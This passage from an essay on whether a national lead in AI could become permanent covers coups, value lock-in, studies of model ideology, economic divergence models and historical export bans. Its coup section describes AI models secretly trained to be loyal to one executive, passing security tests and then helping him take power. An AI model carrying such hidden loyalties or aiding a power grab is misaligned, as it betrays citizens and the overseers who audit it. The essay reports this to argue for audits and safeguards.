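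To dominate, the leader would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which Fearon thinks would be extremely difficult. A dominant country could still choose to keep the world's options open, but it might close them off for respectable reasons. For example, an intelligence explosion could make biological weapons easy to build. Worldwide surveillance might be a sensible temporary defence against them, but it would also help whoever ran it to stay in power.

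### A small group seizes the leading state

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three dangers:

- A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him. The models would pass security tests, spread through the government and the army, and help him take over later.
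- A few executives or officials could have sole use of AI that surpasses people at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to build up their power until they could stage a coup.

In each of these cases, the plotters need fewer accomplices. If a coup depends on 50 officers and each has a 90% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them will is about 0.5%. Copies of one AI model, however, will tend to act the same way, so if the model complies, the plotters may have thousands of helpers at once. But if developers reliably trained the model to refuse, it might be a better safeguard than the consciences of 50 officers.

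Current AI can't replace an army, so a coup by robot soldiers is a future danger. Exclusive access to the strongest models could matter sooner, since companies already use them internally for months before release.

A national lead makes a seizure of power more dangerous because whoever took over the leading state would also gain its lead in AI. The rest of the world could do little to help the country's citizens, and might be taken over next. The danger also depends on how the country organises its AI industry. If several companies have similar models, the others can help detect and resist a plot by one of them, whereas nobody else has the tools to check a single project that is far ahead.

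One way to stop a country's AI companies racing one another is to merge them into a national project. That would give researchers more time to work on safety but put the most powerful AI in very few hands. An agreement on pace between separate companies seems better on both counts, provided each can still inspect what the others are doing.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend setting rules against using AI for coups, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would help even if a coup is unlikely, but a government that planned to abuse its AI would be the least willing to adopt them.

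### Popular models carry their makers' outlook abroad

A lead could also spread one country's values without force, through the models people use every day. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while American companies decide for themselves what their models should treat as harmful. If hundreds of millions of people abroad ask these models about history, politics and how to live, they may adopt some of the values reflected in the answers.

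*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences in 19 models. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without saying they were interested in its opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than asking a chatbot to fill in a political questionnaire.

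One study found that American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, and Baidu's model was more supportive of China and Russia than Alibaba's. The study covers models from 2024, its list of figures includes too many Westerners, and it can't establish what caused the differences.

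A later study, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict it. The study gave ten American and ten Chinese models two questionnaires about morals, in English and in Chinese. It repeated each questionnaire 20 times in each condition and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

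One questionnaire asked whether actions such as divorce can be justified. The models' answers were scored on how well they matched people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. On average, the models scored 0.30 higher against Americans' answers than against Chinese people's. For models made in China, the gap was only 0.03 smaller. Much of the gap came from the models' tolerance of homosexuality and casual sex and their disapproval of corporal punishment. Telling the models that they were Chinese made little difference.

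The two results are compatible because the studies covered different topics. Haslett and colleagues used 19 questions about personal ethics and left out political ones, partly because the survey had no Chinese answers to some of those. A model can answer questions about divorce as an American would and still describe Hong Kong's protesters as Beijing would. Censorship appears most clearly on political subjects. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study of nine models in which the Chinese ones refused 30 to 60% of 145 sensitive questions and the Western ones refused at most 3%.

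Haslett and colleagues' results have limits. Their main analysis of the questionnaire about justified actions leaves out five models that refused to answer some of its questions. The other questionnaire doesn't separate the two nations cleanly, because the average Chinese person's answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people. But the models' tilt towards Americans was much larger than that.

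An American lead in models wouldn't necessarily spread American political views to people who use the models in Chinese. In a working paper, Han and Liu put 260 survey questions to four American and Chinese models and found that the answers depended more on the language of the question than on the model. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

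None of these studies measured whether users change their minds, and companies replace their models every few months. For now, it looks like people can escape a popular model's influence by switching to another. That would be harder if one supplier dominated, which is why Buyl and colleagues want regulators to prevent monopolies. Retraining a model doesn't always remove its influence. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models kept their political correctness after Japanese companies retrained them.

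### How should AI carry American values?

American leaders often say that AI should advance American values, but Drexel thinks they hold three different views of how that would happen, usually without stating them.

Some assume that values follow power. They expect American ideas to spread if the United States wins the technical race, as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, so they think the government only needs to advance AI as fast as possible. Others think people have to build values into the technology and then sell it to the world. Drexel quotes former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wants to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". A third group hopes the two rivals will gradually agree on rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

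Drexel thinks that all three contain some truth but that Washington pays far too much attention to the first. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned its part into a system of censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. He also argues that American AI may be weakening democracy at home through deepfakes and political manipulation. He wants a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should look like.

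Drexel's internet example is good evidence against the idea that a technology keeps the values of the country that invented it. It also makes accidental lock-in through popular products seem less likely, since a determined government can change what it imports. But his aim is to spread American values more effectively, and a reader in Brazil or India might ask why any one country's values should be the world's. Voluntary adoption would be a fair answer as long as people could change their minds later.

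### Would a comfortable future be good enough?

MacAskill thinks that even kind and sensible leaders could do enormous damage by locking in the future too early. His *Better Futures* (2025) separates two ways to improve the long-term future. "Surviving" means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or a takeover by AI. "Flourishing" means making the future better if humanity survives.

He illustrates the difference with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, given survival, achieves only 10% of its potential value. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of reaching that future, a gain of 2% of the best possible outcome. Making the future as good as possible given survival would raise its value from 10% to 100% of its potential. With an 80% chance of survival, that is a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much.

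This result depends mostly on the 10% figure. If futures in which humanity survives achieved 80% of their potential, the two gains would be equal, at 16% each. MacAskill therefore needs to show that a good future could still fall far short of its potential.

He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote this part of the series, describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and very happy, wars have stopped and nature has recovered. They then list ways it could have gone badly wrong without most people noticing. Its citizens might own vast numbers of digital minds that deserve better treatment. They might have filled the universe with blissful beings who never achieve or understand anything, or sacrificed happiness for achievements that don't matter. If the value of a future depends on several such factors multiplied together, ten factors that each reach 90% of their best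 level give only about 35% of the best total.

History partly supports this argument. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and cruel punishments, and often nobody saw these as wrong. Even a well-meaning government would have denied women the vote forever if it had locked in the values of 1800.

The numbers are harder to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles, so their view implies that people should hope for a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than for many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were certain. They add that it might still be wrong to choose such a gamble. Someone who finds even the hope absurd can reject the numbers and keep the more modest conclusion that today's leaders are probably wrong about something important and shouldn't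 make their opinions permanent, which is enough to justify the criterion of no lock-in.

MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society could find its way to a near-best future, rather than for any particular utopia. In a viatopia, catastrophic risk would be low, different moral views could thrive, and many options would remain open. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of reflection might make a longer one possible. A leading country could help by using its first secure years to keep decisions open.

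### Could anything last that long?

Even people who worry about lock-in admit that the case for expecting it is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky lists it among the weakest points of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes three premises of an earlier book by MacAskill: that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity.

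MacAskill argues that lock-in is possible even though everything has changed so far. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but friction stops the ball, and he has to show that history has something similar. He suggests that death, rebellion and foreign competition could stop causing change, and that invention could slow once people have discovered most of what they can. The slowdown in invention is speculative, and a system that nobody has run for even a century could have hidden faults that cause unexpected change.

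This objection is strong against predictions about millions of years but much weaker against predictions about the next two centuries. A regime that lasted 200 years because nobody could remove it would be a disaster for everyone who lived under it, whatever happened afterwards.

### Are some lasting commitments welcome?

Few people would object if the world made its ban on slavery permanent. Such a ban protects people's ability to choose their own lives, so it preserves more choices than it removes. Permanent rule by one party or family does the reverse, because it removes the people who could notice and correct mistakes.

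AI could also make some useful promises possible for the first time. MacAskill suggests that two countries might build their military and police AI to enforce a treaty, and let each other verify that they had done so. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem, but it would rely on the same tools a dictator would use for lock-in.

Even good commitments can contain errors. A permanent ban on slavery would need to specify who counts as a slave, and nobody yet knows whether owning a digital mind would be slavery. Giving such minds full rights might also be a mistake if they multiplied until they outvoted everyone else. So commitments with an end date seem safer than permanent ones when the details are unclear.

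Who makes the commitment also matters. Fascists and liberals can each argue that failing to secure their own values would be reckless because the other side might win later. A commitment that bitter opponents accept is less likely to reflect only one group's opinion.

### Could rivals lock in a bad future together?

A balance of power may not prevent lock-in, even though competition has been one of the main causes of change. MacAskill points out that rival states could each lock in their own regimes. If technology made defence much easier than attack, no state could overthrow another, and the borders and governments of the time might last indefinitely. He adds that if distant star systems were easy to defend and belonged to whoever arrived first, an early scramble for space could divide up most of the resources that anyone will ever have.

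Competition can also lock in an outcome that none of the competitors wants. Suppose each country would like to treat its digital workers well, but doing so slows annual growth by 2 percentage points. A country that did it alone would have an economy about half the size of its rival's after 35 years, so each might decide against it. This resembles Karnofsky's "adversarial technological maturity". Near parity therefore doesn't reliably prevent lock-in unless the rivals can also agree on some limits.

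### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

A country with a long lead in AI may not keep it, and a short lead during an intelligence explosion could be more dangerous than a long one during ordinary progress.

| What to watch | Temporary lead | Lead that may become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The gap | Rivals match each advance within months | Each month of lead brings a larger advantage, and rivals lose the means to catch up |
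| Control of the best models | Several companies have comparable ones, and outsiders can inspect them | One project has abilities that nobody else can use or check |
| Soldiers and officials | They can still refuse an unlawful order | AI systems that answer to one person or office do their work |
| Emergency powers | They expire, and the government gives them up | The government keeps renewing them and uses AI to enforce them |
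| Users abroad | They can switch models or retrain them | Their businesses and public services depend on one supplier |
| New treaties and claims in space | They have review dates and many parties | The leader sets them alone, with no way to revise them |

The present American lead looks temporary by the signs outsiders can see most easily, since China is only months behind and more than one American company is at the frontier. A model's secret loyalty is much harder to observe, because the model would behave normally until its owner needed it. Auditors would have to look for secret loyalties before governments give AI models control of weapons or police. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, the point of no return could come while the leader's power still looks ordinary and its emergency measures still look temporary.

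## Would the wealth be shared beyond the leading country?

A country could come to dominate the world without a war or a coup if its economy grew faster than everyone else's for long enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explores this possibility. Davidson calls the piece speculative, but its argument is simple enough to check with a calculator.

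In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern because it would let a country turn output into workers. A factory owner today can spend profits on machines but can't buy a larger population. With AGI and capable robots, profits could buy more labour, which would produce more output, which would buy still more labour. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson admits that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

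He represents this kind of growth with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's annual growth rate is k times its current size, so a big economy grows faster than a small one. The table uses k = 0.01.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
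| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 8 | 50 | 8.3 | 6 |
| 9 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 |

The larger economy starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller one at 5%. After nine years the rates are 100% and 9%. The formula can't hold for long, because it makes the larger economy infinite after ten years. Real growth would slow as the economy hit physical limits, but the leader could be very far ahead by then.

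The smaller economy nearly doubles over the same period. Its neighbour's growth doesn't make its people poorer, so a widening gap doesn't by itself violate the criterion of shared prosperity. But they would always be outbid for scarce things such as minerals and energy, and they would have little to bargain with if the leader decided to treat them badly.

### Would trade or copying keep others in the race?

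The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but Davidson points out that countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

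Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world's output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, and that the leader might only need to threaten one to get favourable terms. A sudden end to trade seems very unlikely in a democracy, since American voters threw out the government during the Great Depression, when output fell by less than a third.

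Davidson takes copying most seriously. Other countries can imitate each new technology that the leader has to invent. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign engineers can also take apart a robot or a chip to learn how it works.

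The leader's companies would spread the technology too, because they would want foreign customers. AGI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct workers in, for example, German factories, which would build new robots. If only one American company had such AI, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, most of the gains might go to the German factories.

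Competition between American companies lowers the prices that foreigners pay, but it also leaves each company less time for safety precautions. Merging the companies into a national project would ease that time pressure but raise prices for foreigners.

Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent would deter countries from excluding others from trade. If 51 of 100 equally rich people traded only with one another, they could outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. He finds this only partly reassuring, because a national government can stop its own regions from breaking away, and countries that share an ideology may trust each other not to break away.

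He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to forbid sales that its companies wanted to make, which would reduce its income. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try it. A country that got far enough ahead could then make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

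The wealth might not even reach most people in the leading country. Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of machines that could build copies of themselves, and had nine months before a competitor caught up. If the machines doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion of them, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. If they doubled once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. He considered it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world, but now thinks it more plausible.

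### When does a lead feed on itself?

Whether an economic lead lasts depends on the balance between the forces that spread technology and those that reinforce the leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models these forces. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps widening by itself until nothing the follower can do would restore the balance in time to matter.

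The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, and in their hardware (chips, data centres and energy). When investment responds slowly, the model also tracks a gap in ordinary capital. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the income from both pays for more hardware. But imitation and saturated markets shrink the gaps.

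If hardware is plentiful, two equations decide the outcome:

- yearly change in the technology gap = *b* × deployment gap − *a* × technology gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = *c* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap

Here *a* and *d* are the rates at which the two gaps would each close on their own, and *b* and *c* are how strongly each gap feeds the other. The lead widens if *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*. Suppose the two gaps are equal and each would close by 20% a year. If each also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year, even though the follower copies just as fast as before.

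A hardware shortage can widen the lead, even if it limits how widely the leader can use its AI, because the leader has more income and may be the only country that can afford enough hardware. The lead can also widen if the technology gap directly causes itself to grow, as in an intelligence explosion. In the equations, *a* is then negative, and the lead widens no matter how quickly the deployment gap would close by itself.

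Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Between 20% and 24% of the runs converged. The next table gives the share in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Leader's initial head start | If investment responds quickly | If it responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
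| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start widened the gap but hardly changed how many runs converged. A country could therefore become dominant from a three-month lead if the feedback was strong, or lose a two-year lead if it was weak.

To get a hundredfold gap from a level start, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years. No gap that large exists between great powers, though some exist between other countries. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article from the United Nations Development Programme, notes that incomes in Singapore are nearly 200 times those in Afghanistan. Many of the model's diverging runs didn't reach a hundredfold gap, and in those the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

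### How much should anyone trust these percentages?

The percentages show how much of the range of assumptions leads to each outcome, not how probable each outcome is, and Sytsma had to choose the range. The number that controls whether the technology gap reinforces itself runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. It is above zero in five-eighths of the draws, and all of those diverge automatically.

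The upper limit depends partly on a guess. Sytsma assumes that a quarter of the speed-up from automated AI research would stay with the leader after imitation, but nobody has good evidence for that fraction or for a smaller one such as a tenth. If only a tenth stayed, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.21, and about 41% of the draws would diverge automatically instead of 63%.

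The comparison between causes is more useful than the totals. A self-reinforcing technology gap was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, much more than its share of all the draws. Nearly all the other runs reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. This second route is slower. A summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to a hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one.

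Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware. It prevented the hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases with a self-reinforcing technology gap and 93% of cases without one, though the 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs. Limiting the leader's sales in other countries worked much less well, preventing the hundredfold gap in fewer than 1% of cases with a self-reinforcing technology gap and about 19% of cases without one. Acting early generally worked better than acting forcefully later.

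Only a powerful follower could respond in these ways. China could restrict exports of gallium, a metal used in chips, because it produces most of the world's supply, but Peru and Kenya have nothing comparable. A campaign to cripple the leader's economy would also increase the risk of war.

The model also assumes that AI stays under human control, that it can replace human labour completely, and that the blocs don't explicitly trade goods. The last assumption matters most here because Davidson expects the technology to spread through trade. Sytsma says his report is not an analysis of welfare, and the follower in a diverging run may still be getting richer every year.

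### Who uses AI now?

Because so much depends on how quickly AI spreads, current adoption is useful evidence. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period, using anonymised data from its own products adjusted for internet access and other differences between countries. The figures for 2025 come from a Microsoft report (2026), those for early 2026 from its successor (Microsoft, 2026), and the latest from *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), an article by the Spanish news agency EFE.

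| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening in percentage points, as news reports say, but the ratio has barely moved because use in poorer countries is growing at almost the same percentage rate. These figures look more like AI spreading everywhere from unequal starting points than like poorer countries falling ever further behind.

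The United States leads in AI models but not in AI use. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, ranks it 21st, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI. *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, from the Finnish technology site ETN, reports rates of 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 49.6% in France. A rich country, at least, can evidently become a heavy user of AI without leading in its development.

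Microsoft's estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). According to ETN, Microsoft also doesn't yet count some newer services, and including them should raise China's rate in particular. That would probably narrow the gap between North and South in the table, because China appears to be counted in the South. The averages imply that the North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people, too few to include China. The measure also counts a student who asks one question the same as a company that runs its accounts with AI.

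Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to use Anthropic's own model, Claude, 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person, so Claude use is unequal but less so than income. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that inequality between countries had grown, with the top 20 countries' share of use per person rising from 45% to 48%, while use within the United States was becoming more even. In January, Anthropic (2026) had estimated that use per person could be equal across American states within two to five years.

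Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports Anthropic's warning that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones. But the warning applies only if countries that use AI more also gain more in productivity, which usage figures can't establish. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's research doesn't support a newspaper headline saying its figures show rich countries' use of AI deepening inequality.

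Many of the obstacles to using AI in poor countries would remain whichever country led. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and a device. It also finds that people use AI less in countries whose main languages have little online text, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. UNDP reports that about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and that fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.

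Besides this "capability gap", UNDP describes a "vulnerability gap", in which the people who gain least may also lose most. Women's jobs are about twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation. A country with a weak power grid could host data centres for foreign companies and get the pollution while most of the profit goes elsewhere.

### Who gets the money?

AI use is spreading across countries faster than AI ownership. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, reports that private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, which ranked second. Public money makes the contrast less extreme, with Chinese government spending estimated at $56 billion for 2025 in a figure the paper cites. In the European Union, private investment from 2013 to 2024 totaled roughly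 $50 billion, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States.

If AI turns out to be very profitable, most of the profits will go to whoever owns the AI companies. Foreigners can buy shares, and Norway's state investment fund already owns part of most large American technology companies. But people in poor countries own very few shares, so they will benefit mainly as customers, from falling prices. The Council of Economic Advisers cites research finding that the price of AI output falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the model.

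The paper asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, like the one between industrialising countries and the rest of the world in the nineteenth century. It doesn't give a firm forecast. The studies it collects estimate that AI will raise output by about 1% to more than 45%. These figures are for the United States or the whole world, so they don't show how poor countries would fare. One of the studies finds that American gains are largest, and countries diverge, if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers. That makes sense, because cheap labour is the main thing many poor countries have to sell.

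The paper also contains some evidence against a divergence. It quotes a Microsoft finding that seven countries have models among the world's best 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the frontier. It suggests that poor countries might skip a stage of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without building a full landline network. But its policy section is about keeping America ahead, and its introduction says the administration wants "global dominance through technology exports". Exports do spread a technology, but they help the buyer most when several sellers are competing, and dominance usually means less competition.

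### Will institutions decide who gains?

Two countries can get the same technology and end up with very different results. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) starts from an example that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made famous. The Black Death killed 30 to 50% of Europeans and made labour scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold down workers' pay, and serfdom grew stronger, while Western lords did not, and workers' growing bargaining power weakened feudalism. A shock that hit both regions turned a fairly small difference in institutions into a large one.

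Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be a shock of this kind. It affects many industries at once, it changes faster than the law, access to it is very unequal, and governments disagree about what it is. Old laws then shape the response in ways no one intended. In a 2024 study, American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because the law was stricter about copyright. China had passed rules specifically on deepfakes two years earlier, though officials often applied them poorly.

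In general, they expect institutions to diverge more if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. If it advances slowly and spreads fast, governments have time to learn from one another. They want governments to follow frontier research closely, collect data on how people use AI, plan for several scenarios, and extend internet access. They think poorer countries can also find their own uses for the technology, as India did with a digital payment system that gave millions of people poorly served by banks much better access to financial services.

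The argument is plausible but has so far been hard to test. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister, spent heavily on chips and now has the highest rate of AI use, as Nagar and Eaves would predict. But it is also small and rich, which could explain its high rate of use equally well. Institutions can also differ without making anyone poor, since Europe and the United States regulate AI quite differently and both are wealthy.

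If Nagar and Eaves are right, one way a leading country affects other countries' chances of sharing the wealth is by how fast it develops AI. A pause that gives American researchers more time to work on safety would also give a ministry in Nairobi more time to train its staff. But useful products, including medicines, would arrive later for everyone.

### What would it cost the leader to share?

A leading country can agree to share the wealth rather than leave the outcome to markets and other countries' institutions. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies offer access to AI in return for restraint. Members of the agreement would hold their own frontier developers to common safety standards and help prevent non-members from getting dangerous systems. The members that gained most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with poorer members.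 A country that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models.

The benefits could include subsidised use of models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to help choose among these, partly because many of them feel that similar nuclear programmes delivered less than they promised. UNDP warns that many laptops from the One Laptop per Child project went unused because schools lacked trained teachers, good local material and reliable internet, and this warning applies to AI benefits too.

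Subsidised access might be surprisingly cheap. If it cost $5 a month to serve one person, serving a billion people would cost $60 billion a year. If prices then fell ninefold, the low end of the range above, the same service would cost less than $7 billion. (The $5 is invented, and people would probably want newer and more expensive models as they appeared.)

For the leader, the larger risk is strategic, because a country that received chips could leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe recognises this as a serious danger. Remote access is safer for the leader, which can switch the service off, but a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on that service becomes dependent on Washington. O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen the recipients and still hold up if a country defects, and nobody has yet worked out how to provide both.

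He also leaves open whether China could join. If it could, the United States would have to give up some of its lead. If it couldn't, China would see the club as a way to keep it behind, and the safety rules wouldn't apply to the United States' main rival.

Companies could share wealth directly through a windfall commitment, a promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Suppose a company pledges half of its annual profits above $1 trillion, a level no company has come close to. With profits of $1.5 trillion, it would owe $250 billion, or about $30 for each person on Earth. With profits of $50 trillion, it would owe about $3,000 per person. The pledge would matter only if AI transformed the economy, which is also when other countries would need the money most.

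A company's promise to share its future AI profits is hard to believe because making it costs the company almost nothing. It has the same commitment problem as a rising state's promise of restraint, since a company rich enough to owe trillions would have the money and influence to renegotiate. Its own government might also tax the profits before they left the country. The company could make the promise more credible by giving shares to an independent international trust now, while it still needs investors, but its owners would immediately lose part of their stake.

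Publishing a model's weights shares the technology itself, since users can adapt the model to a local language and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. The developer loses sales and control over the model, and its rivals get a free starting point.

Chinese companies, which trail the American ones, currently do most of this sharing. They publish strong models partly because low prices help them win users from better American products. People in poor countries therefore benefit when the two competitors are fairly close. If the American lead doubled from seven months to 14, the free Chinese models would fall another seven months behind the frontier. This could matter a great deal to a software company in Lagos that competes with firms in California, though it might not matter much to a village clinic.

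The leader could give up less by publishing its own older models. If China is seven months behind, an American model released ten months ago probably gives Chinese companies little general ability that they lack, though it might still help them in areas such as cyber operations, where the gap can be wider. American companies would lose the customers who were happy with a ten-month-old model, and there could be a lot of them, judging by how many people already choose cheap Chinese models.

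## What do earlier industrial technologies show?

Two earlier technological leads have ended, so people can see what the leaders did with them. Britain was far ahead in steam power and mechanised textiles for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are better evidence than a government's promises about how it would use a lead.

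### How Britain tried to keep its machines

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 to keep machinery and skilled workers in the country. Under an Irish law of 1785, anyone who recruited textile workers to go abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

Workers left anyway. Samuel Slater sailed from England after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machinery, and he set up America's first successful water-powered cotton mill. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, left secretly and helped found Belgium's machine industry. French manufacturers sent agents to English workshops to tempt workers with high wages. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11.

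A machine was much less useful without someone who understood it. In 1783 somebody shipped a spinning mule, then the most advanced spinning machine, to Philadelphia, where a local mechanic failed to assemble it. In the 1820s the London engineer Henry Maudslay thought the French could copy the new machines from drawings in encyclopaedias, while manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought the French would need a full-size example.

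Skilled workers were therefore the most important resource to keep, and the hardest. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1824 that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop them leaving, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The committee also thought the law unjust, since richer people could take their money abroad freely. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year but kept most of the ban on exporting machines, so machine-makers could leave the country but often couldn't sell their machines abroad from home. In a later debate, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, a member complained that Britain's best machine-makers were emigrating to build abroad what they could have built in England.

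*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. In August 1843, William Gladstone, then head of the Board of Trade and later prime minister, asked the House of Commons to end it. His speech in Hansard describes how smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If customs officers seized some of them, nobody else wanted those pieces, so the owners bought them back for almost nothing and exported them again.

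Gladstone also calculated that the ban achieved little. Foreign manufacturers paid 20 to 30% more than British ones for equally good machines. If they could buy British machines legally, they would still pay for transport and import duties, so they would save only 5 to 10%. Machinery made up about 5% of the cost of the finished goods, so repeal would make foreign goods cheaper by half a percent at most.

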